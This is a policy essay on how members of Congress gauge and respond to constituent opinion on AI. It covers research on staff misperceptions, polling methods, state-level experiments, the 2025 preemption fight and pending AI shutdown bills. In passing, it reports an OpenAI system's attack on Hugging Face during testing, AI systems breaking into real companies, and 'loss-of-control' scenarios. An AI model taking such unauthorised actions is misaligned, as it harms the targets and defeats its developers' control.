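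This result is worrying because a data center company could ask its employees to write about AI, and staff might take their letters as a better guide to local opinion than letters from the neighbors. But each group in the experiment had only 17 to 36 people. Even with 36 in both groups, the margin of error on the 28-point gap between employees and ordinary constituents would be about 22 points, so the difference is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

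The second experiment concerned campaign donors. Half the staff saw four statements, each saying they had developed a new perspective on a policy after speaking with a certain kind of person. The other half saw the same four plus a fifth about a group that had given money to their member's campaign. Staff reported only how many statements they agreed with, so nobody had to admit to being influenced by a donor. The averages were 2.84 and 3.30, which implies that about 45% agreed with the statement about donors. But the margin of error was about 53 points, so the true share could be anywhere from zero to nearly 100%.

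Broockman and Skovron suspected that unrepresentative contact caused the errors they found. Gun owners were nearly twice as likely as other people to have contacted an official about gun policy, and politicians' largest error was on background checks. But officeholders were slightly more accurate overall than candidates, who hear from fewer people and so should be more accurate if contact misleads politicians. Republican officeholders did overestimate conservatism by 2.8 points more than expected, which gives the theory some support. Broockman and Skovron call their evidence on this point tentative, partly because they had no data on who contacts state legislators.

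#### Tests in other countries

Pilet, Sheffer and colleagues (2023) interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland for *Do Politicians Outside the United States Also Think Voters Are More Conservative*. Most of them also overestimated how conservative the public was. But *Politicians believe voters to be more conservative than they really are*, the team's article in The Conversation, reports that right-wing citizens in these countries were no more politically active than left-wing ones, so unequal activism can't be the whole explanation. The article suggests a psychological explanation, that conservatives overestimate how many people share their views while liberals underestimate it.

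*Inaccurate Politicians* (2023), which also draws on 866 politicians in four countries, found that they were hardly better than ordinary citizens at estimating public opinion. Receiving mail from constituents apparently didn't make their estimates much more accurate.

Other research suggests that people with political influence mostly assume the public shares their opinions. Alexander Furnas and Timothy LaPira studied Americans who shape policy without holding elected office, such as government officials, lobbyists and journalists. *A Comment on "The People Think What I Think"* (Baldwin, Becker and colleagues, 2024) reports that strong supporters of a policy overestimated public support for it by about 10 points, and strong opponents underestimated it by about as much. Politicians can also misjudge people's circumstances. The Niskanen Center's *Elites Misperceive the Public* describes research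 by Adam Thal, who found that politicians overestimated how much their constituents were struggling financially.

Contact with interest groups probably explains some of the errors, but the evidence that staff and other political insiders project their own views onto constituents is at least as strong. An aide can test for this by writing down a guess before looking at each poll. If the guesses are consistently too close to the aide's own opinion, reading the mail more carefully won't fix the problem.

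### Three alternatives to counting mail

#### A district poll

The most direct way to find out what a district thinks is to poll randomly chosen residents. With 400 responses, the margin of error is about 5 points by the simple formula, or about 6 after weighting like that in the Annenberg survey. That is precise enough to show whether jobs or art worries more people, but not to detect a small change from one year to the next.

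The main drawback of polling is cost. If one person in 50 responds, a pollster has to contact 20,000 residents to get 400 answers, and a professional poll can easily cost tens of thousands of dollars. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues note that House offices can't poll their constituents regularly. A questionnaire on the member's website is much cheaper, but residents choose whether to answer it, so its results have the same selection problem as mail.

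Most of the politicians Broockman and Skovron surveyed hadn't commissioned any polls. Those who reported more polls weren't significantly more accurate about their constituents' opinions, perhaps because campaign polls often focus on who is winning. To learn what constituents think about AI, an office would have to ask about it specifically.

#### Estimates modeled from national polls

Researchers can estimate a district's opinion from a national survey using multilevel regression and poststratification, usually called MRP. The method has four steps:

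1. Start with a large national survey that asks the question.
2. Build a statistical model of how the answers vary with age, race, education, gender and place.
3. Use the model to predict the answer for every type of resident in the district.
4. Weight each prediction by the number of such residents, taken from the census, and add up the results.

Suppose the model predicts that 70% of residents without a college degree and 55% of those with a degree see a high risk of job loss. If 60% of the district's adults have no degree, the estimate for the district is 0.60 × 70 + 0.40 × 55, or 64%. A real model would divide residents into many more groups.

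MRP costs little once someone has run the survey, and it can be fairly accurate. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues cite a test in which modeled estimates of climate opinion came within about 7 points of independent data on congressional districts. Nearly three-quarters of the staff who answered the climate question were off by more than that.

The method needs a large survey, though. The one Broockman and Skovron used had about 129 people per House district, while Pew's October survey on AI had about 12. With so few local answers, the model relies mostly on the district's demographics. It might give two similar suburbs the same estimate even if a company has just announced a data center in one of them. The method is therefore better suited to measuring worries about jobs or extinction than opinions on local disputes.

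Accurate data on constituents' views helps only if legislative staff use it. When researchers offered staff such data, few used it, according to PoliSciData's *Beyond the Dashboard*.

#### Citizen panels

Some members of Congress invite randomly selected residents to meet online, compare policy options and report their conclusions. In the Ohio State survey, 66% of those asked were interested in taking part, and 67% considered such panels more legitimate than the current process. Far fewer would probably turn up, since people tend to overstate their willingness to participate.

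Panels can reach residents who never write. Neblo reports that previously disengaged people prepared for these meetings and contributed more than people who already called their representative's office. In past forums, 94% of participants called them very valuable for democracy and said they would do another. Neblo has an interest in the forums' success because he has designed many of them and directs the institute that studies them, but he acknowledges that offices lack the time and resources to hold them regularly.

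A panel on AI could show a legislator which safeguards residents favor after hearing the arguments, but it wouldn't measure what the whole district thinks now. A panel of 30 residents would have a margin of error of about 18 points even if everyone invited came. Participants also change their minds as they learn. After forums in Chile, for example, support for a common pension fund rose by 7%.

### What mail can add to a poll

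Polls usually give equal weight to everyone's answer. A resident who had never thought about voice-cloning scams until the pollster called counts as much as a widow who lost her savings to one. A legislator may reasonably want to give the widow's view more weight, because she has more at stake. A letter in her own words shows how strongly she feels and how a new law might have helped. Taking the trouble to write is an imperfect measure of how strongly someone feels, though, because writing is easier for people with a degree and free time.

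Mail can also contain facts that pollsters wouldn't think to ask about. A paralegal may know that her firm stopped hiring juniors after it bought an AI system. An illustrator can name the website from which a company copied her pictures. Staff should check such accounts before relying on them, but an account can be useful even if it isn't representative. If three residents describe the same scam involving the same bank, the office has good reason to call the bank, even if only 10% of constituents' mail about AI concerns scams.

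## Whether feedback changes what legislators say and do

Legislators can know what their constituents think about AI and still ignore it. In experiments in state legislatures, constituents' opinions and messages changed some votes, but on bills unrelated to AI. The evidence on AI comes mostly from what legislators say and from a few episodes in which they faced pressure from voters, companies, party leaders and events at about the same time.

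### How legislators sort AI harms

If constituents shape what legislators worry about, the two groups should have similar worries. *What Washington Says About AGI*, an analysis from January 2026, covered every member of Congress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The analysis used one AI model to search for each member's public statements and another to score them on three scales: how seriously the member took AGI, how much they feared for humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China.

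The search found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 members, about 28% of Congress. The author judged that only about 20 took AGI seriously and listed 21 names, ten of them Republicans. Six of those Republicans were mostly or only concerned about losing an AI race to China, compared with one of the other eleven members. Three of the members most concerned about safety have technical training, so they could have reached their views without hearing from constituents. Bill Foster used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s, Ted Lieu has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer is studying for a master's in machine learning.

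The scores are rough, as the author admits, and they measure only public statements. One commenter who works in politics warned that a member can voice concern about a problem and then vote against every bill that addresses it. The author also didn't score statements about job loss, fraud or artists' pay, so the analysis can't show how members rank AI's harms. But the author published the quotes, so someone could sort them by harm with little effort.

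Members' statements can also change quickly. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, wasn't on the January list. At the House roundtable in April, he asked whether the AI race meant "engineering our own destruction", according to the office of Rep. Dave Min, a California Democrat. Other members brought up chatbots handling sensitive government data, the war with Iran and energy use. Min predicted how AI would affect people in members' districts, but he didn't pass on complaints from them.

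Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist, advised Senator Mark Kelly on AI in 2023 and 2024 through a science fellowship. Her job included meeting constituents, companies and federal agencies. In her summer school slides, *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (2025), she wrote that Congress worries about "the same AI topics as everyone else" and listed safety, bias, deception, copyright, liability, environmental impacts, national security, education and elections. *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress* (2026), a later version of the talk, adds privacy, misinformation and finance.

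Neither list includes jobs, although 65% of adults in the ABC News poll saw a high risk of mass job loss. The omission is a reason to doubt that Congress and the public have the same priorities. But a slide is limited evidence, and the Senate's nine private forums on AI in late 2023 included one on the workforce and another on "risks and doomsday scenarios".

Wagstaff also describes helping to create a bill on teaching consumers about AI. It began as one item on a list of ideas that Kelly's office ranked by priority. Wagstaff then looked for a Republican to co-lead it, and one office asked whether the bill could cost nothing. A merged 2025 version provides no money. Wagstaff tells her audiences that individual voices can have a large influence, but her slides don't give an example of a constituent who changed a policy.

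### Experiments on real votes

Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested whether feedback changes votes during a 2008 special session in New Mexico on how to spend a budget surplus. They polled more than 10,000 residents about the governor's plan and sent a randomly chosen half of the 70 state representatives the results for their own districts. In *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), they report that these representatives were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

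This fits the evidence that politicians often misjudge their districts. A representative who wants to follow local opinion but has it wrong will vote differently once she sees a poll, while one who already knows what people think and disagrees probably won't.

Daniel Bergan tested the effect of messages rather than polls. In *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), supporters of a New Hampshire campaign emailed randomly chosen legislators about a bill on smoke-free workplaces, which raised support for the bill by about 20 percentage points. For *Call Your Legislator* (2015), Bergan and Richard Cole arranged for constituents to phone randomly chosen Michigan legislators about an anti-bullying bill, and they estimated the effect at about 12 points. Michigan has only 148 legislators, so the true effect could easily be several points higher or lower.

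All three effects are large for such small interventions, but the same effort would probably achieve less in Congress. A member of New Hampshire's House represents about 3,300 people, earns $100 a year and has no personal staff. A member of Congress represents about 760,000 people, so one email to a New Hampshire representative is equivalent, relative to population, to about 230 emails to a member of Congress. Congressional staff may also summarize those 230 emails in one line of a mail report.

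The effect of feedback also depends on the issue. Few voters choose a party because of its position on smoke-free workplaces, so a legislator can change her mind without offending anyone important. The same may be true of some AI bills, since neither party has a settled position on AI. It is less likely to be true of a ban on superintelligence, which Republicans in Congress mostly dismiss.

#### Stories and expert information about AI

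In an experiment for *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023), Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with a think tank that emailed more than 7,000 state legislators about AI. Some legislators received a story about a person affected by AI, some received expert information, and others received a plainer message. The Schiffs then tracked who opened the links or signed up for a webinar. The stories attracted about as much interest as the expert information, and both attracted more than the plainer message.

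That is encouraging for someone like the bookkeeper who fears AI will replace her, because she can tell her own story without knowing the research. But opening a link is a small commitment, and the emails came from a think tank, not a constituent. The experiment shows how to get a legislator's attention but doesn't show whether that attention affects votes.

### Whether the public leads Congress on AI

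Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asked whether Congress talks more about AI when the public does. He collected 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress, and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He searched each group for words about three themes: innovation (economic growth and productivity), ethics (social harms such as bias), and competition with countries such as China.

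Schiff tests whether the public's tweets about AI help predict how often Congress tweets about it. A statistical model first predicts Congress's weekly number of tweets from its past numbers. Schiff then adds the public's tweets to the model to see whether the prediction improves. It would improve if, for example, Congress regularly tweeted more than its own past would suggest in weeks when the public tweeted unusually often. He also runs the test in reverse, to see whether Congress's tweets help predict the public's.

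Each row of the table shows how Congress's tweets changed in the same week that the public's tweets rose by one standard deviation, a typical swing from week to week.

| Theme | Congress's usual weekly tweets | Extra tweets | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 4% | 0.733 |

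In the other direction, a similar rise in Congress's tweets was associated with only 2.4% more tweets from the public. A second model, which used the previous two weeks and included the newspaper, gave similar results. Schiff concludes that the public leads Congress's attention to AI, but only on AI in general and its economic side.

The "only" is doubtful, because the data are consistent with equal influence on ethics and innovation. The effect for ethics missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance, but that doesn't establish that it was smaller than the effect for innovation. The two effects differ by 0.2 tweets, with a margin of error of about 0.5. That margin follows from the p-values, which imply margins of roughly 0.35 tweets for ethics and 0.37 for innovation.

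The economic theme mainly covers growth, productivity and training, so the result doesn't show that Congress listens when people fear for their jobs. People who tweet with the hashtag #AI also don't represent the public well. Many are probably enthusiasts or work in technology, while a truck driver worried about self-driving trucks has no particular reason to use the hashtag.

Public tweets can predict what members of Congress tweet without causing it. If a company released an impressive AI system on a Monday, enthusiasts might tweet about it that afternoon and members of Congress on Thursday. The public would appear to lead even if no member had read the public's tweets. Schiff warns against a causal reading for this reason, and notes that an earlier study of 100 policy topics didn't find that the general public led Congress.

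Over the three years, ethics grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about half, while its share of the public's AI tweets rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Something other than the public's tweets clearly affected Congress, and campaigners, academics and journalists are plausible causes. This was before ChatGPT, when far fewer people had a personal reason to care about AI, so the relationship between the public's tweets and Congress's may be different now.

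### The 2025 vote on state AI laws

The AI industry's biggest defeat in Congress was over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. In May 2025, the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill by one vote. The bill contained a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have opposed it. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause.

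The clause had united opponents who had very different worries and did not need to agree on which harm was worst. Child-safety groups wanted states to be able to regulate chatbots. Musicians and actors wanted to keep laws such as Tennessee's, which protects performers from AI copies of their voices. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors also objected. People who feared human extinction could join them because states were the only American governments writing safety rules for advanced AI.

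Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee played the decisive part. She negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, the clause's main supporter in the Senate, that would have cut its term from ten years to five and made exceptions for children's safety and performers' likenesses. She then abandoned the compromise, saying it could still let technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. Tennessee has a large music industry, so she appears to have been responding to organized constituents.

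Other explanations are plausible. Governors and attorneys general were defending their own powers, and a Republican senator may care more about a call from her governor than about a thousand emails. Blackburn had campaigned on children's online safety for years, so she may have needed little persuading.

Opposition to the clause was much smaller than the 99 votes to remove it. Cruz himself voted for removal once it was clear that he had lost. Republicans had 53 seats and the vice president's tie-breaking vote, so with every Democrat opposed, four Republican defections were enough to defeat the clause. If public pressure changed the result, it may have done so by changing only a few senators' votes.

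Campaigners claim some credit. Adam Billen, who helps to run the advocacy group Encode, says in his biography in *Voters Warn Trahan* that he "helped defeat" the moratorium. He probably did, but any group in a winning coalition can make that claim, and it is hard to prove. The victory was also incomplete, because in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling officials to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with his policy.

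### The pressure on Lori Trahan

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, faced a campaign aimed at her personally. In 2026 she was working with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, on a national AI law that would override some state laws. The main events were:

- In May, Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other groups publicized a petition asking her not to support preemption. ARI followed it with ads telling residents of her district to call her.
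- On June 4 she and Obernolte published a draft that would have preempted state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- On July 23 they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest AI developers to assess catastrophic risks, submit to independent audits and report incidents. It would stop states from adding their own requirements in these areas.
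- On September 16 she and Don Beyer led a letter from ten members urging House leaders to act on AI immediately.
- On November 19 she published a summary of a revised bill that would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one.

The last change is close to what the campaigners wanted, but the representative may not have made the November revision in response to her constituents' May petition. She published the June draft despite the petition, and much else happened before November.

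MacKenzie reports in *ARI Launches Massachusetts Ad Campaign Urging Rep. Trahan to Oppose Preemption* that the petition had more than 4,000 signatures when the ads began. The signatures came from the whole state, which has nine congressional districts. If Trahan's district supplied an average share, about 440 of her constituents signed, or one adult in 1,400. The campaign emphasized children's safety, civil rights and deepfakes, whereas the FRONTIER Act is mostly about catastrophic risk, so many signers may have had no opinion about who should audit advanced AI models.

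The September letter doesn't look like a response to the ads. *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) gives two reasons for the letter, an OpenAI system's attack on Hugging Face and the warnings from AI companies' leaders and researchers, and doesn't mention constituents. The ads were aimed at only one of the letter's ten signers, so they can't explain why the other nine joined. The signers also asked for fast federal action, which some people who signed the petition would have feared.

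A press release is weak evidence of why a politician changed position. Politicians like to say they are listening to voters, but one who has just changed her position under pressure may prefer to give another reason, such as a cyberattack.

#### Rival explanations for the November revision

At least five other things could have led Trahan to accept stronger state laws:

- **Her party.** House Democrats rejected the June draft within hours, and labor unions and consumer advocates objected too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
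- **The election.** Democrats won the House on November 3, so from January she will need fewer Republican votes.
- **The new leadership.** Ted Lieu said on November 9 that he would reject a bill that stopped states from going further than federal law. Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest House post on November 18, the day before Trahan published her revision.
- **State legislators.** Members of the Massachusetts legislature had asked her not to override their laws.
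- **The summer's incidents.** AI systems breaking into real companies may have convinced her that the country needed stricter rules from any government willing to write them.

The timing best fits the election and the party as explanations. The revision came 16 days after the vote but about six months after the petition. Lieu took a similar position although ARI's ads didn't target him, so a Democrat could evidently reach it without them.

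Constituents could still have had an indirect influence. The Democrats who rejected the June draft may have heard from the same groups, and state legislators answer to many of the same voters. Trahan's office could help show whether they did by comparing the dates of the calls it received with the dates of its drafts. The campaign would deserve more credit if staff started to rewrite the preemption section in June, soon after a surge in local calls, than if they started on November 4.

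### Money, party leaders and the president

Constituents compete with people who have easier access to legislators. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman measured the advantage donors have in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016). A political group asked 191 congressional offices to discuss the same policy with some of its local members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. When the request called them donors instead of just constituents, members of Congress and senior staff were three to four times as likely to attend.

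AI companies and investors have spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favors national rules over state ones, began in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It reported raising $125 million by the end of the year. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stricter safeguards. Brad Carson, one of Public First's leaders, is also president of ARI. An office that received calls prompted by ARI's ads should therefore have known that both sides had wealthy allies, though the callers were still real people.

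These early figures don't show how much influence the money bought. Political committees often support candidates who already agree with them, so a legislator who votes as her donors want might have done so without the donation. Money could also influence legislators without being spent, if they avoid a position because they fear attack ads. That effect would be almost impossible to see in voting records.

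The AI industry is divided over regulation. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have supported independent checks on how companies develop AI, according to NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). Many companies would accept some federal rules in exchange for relief from 50 sets of state rules. Constituents who put pressure on a state legislature can therefore have an indirect influence in Washington, by making companies more willing to negotiate there.

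Party leaders have more visible power, since they decide which bills reach the floor. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* on September 17 that none of the 11 had received a full House vote. The Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, had said that week that companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to, and that a moratorium would make America lose its lead over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, wanted Congress to act immediately. But NPR also reported that leaders of both parties had shown little interest in earlier proposals, and that Democrats seemed ready to wait until they controlled at least one chamber.

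A constituent who persuades her representative may therefore get a co-sponsor, a speech or a signature on a letter, but no vote. According to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI-related measure that Congress seemed likely in late September to pass before the election was the bill on data centers' electricity costs. Local opposition has been most visible on that subject, yet the bill stalled in the Senate.

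The president can veto a bill even if constituents, donors and party leaders all want it. Trump has resisted calls for more oversight of AI companies. Republicans who fear losing his support have a strong reason to follow him, even though more than half of Republican adults told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast.

Constituents probably have the most influence when their party has no firm position and a few votes can decide the result, as in the 2025 Senate fight. They have much less when a bill depends on a speaker or president who opposes it. Similarly, in Britain, more than 125 legislators have backed ControlAI's call for regulation, but the government has not supported a ban.

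### Where the two bills stand

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. At the end of November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill would require certain companies to stay able to shut down their AI systems and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

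The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A system that a company offers to others is covered only if it also earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year. Rozen (2026), in *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers*, reports that the department could step in during a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action that its developer didn't intend.

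Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the bill might not have covered that attack. It excludes incidents during structured testing, and it applies to systems that companies offer to others. The attack began in a test and involved an unreleased model.

Resistbot's form letter *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, which uses the attack to argue for the bill, had 776 signers, fewer than two per House district. The letter describes the bill as "just introduced", so it can't have prompted the bill's introduction. Letters like this could still help the bill attract co-sponsors. Staff members who receive one should remember that the sender may want protection against the kind of incident the bill doesn't cover.

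Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the session ends in early January. That would be quick for a bill still in committee, but he will soon have more influence over the House's agenda. He is also drafting a broader bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would let states go further.

#### The superintelligence ban

The bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar has much poorer prospects. It defines superintelligence as a system that either exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Companies would need federal approval before deploying other advanced systems. Cappelletti reported in September that the Republican Congress had failed to unite behind even much milder AI rules. Johnson opposes any moratorium, so a House vote before January is very unlikely.

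In January the new Democratic majority will take control of the House floor from Johnson, but Trump could still veto the bill, and many Democrats may not support the ban. Lieu and Trahan, who both take catastrophic risk seriously, have focused on shutdown powers, audits and incident reports, measures that would still let companies develop more capable systems.

Any bill that hasn't passed when a Congress ends in early January expires, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it under a new number. Constituents may keep sending form messages with the old number for months. An office that sorts its mail by bill should count those messages with the ones that use the new number, or support for the bill will seem to drop sharply just as Congress starts to reconsider it.
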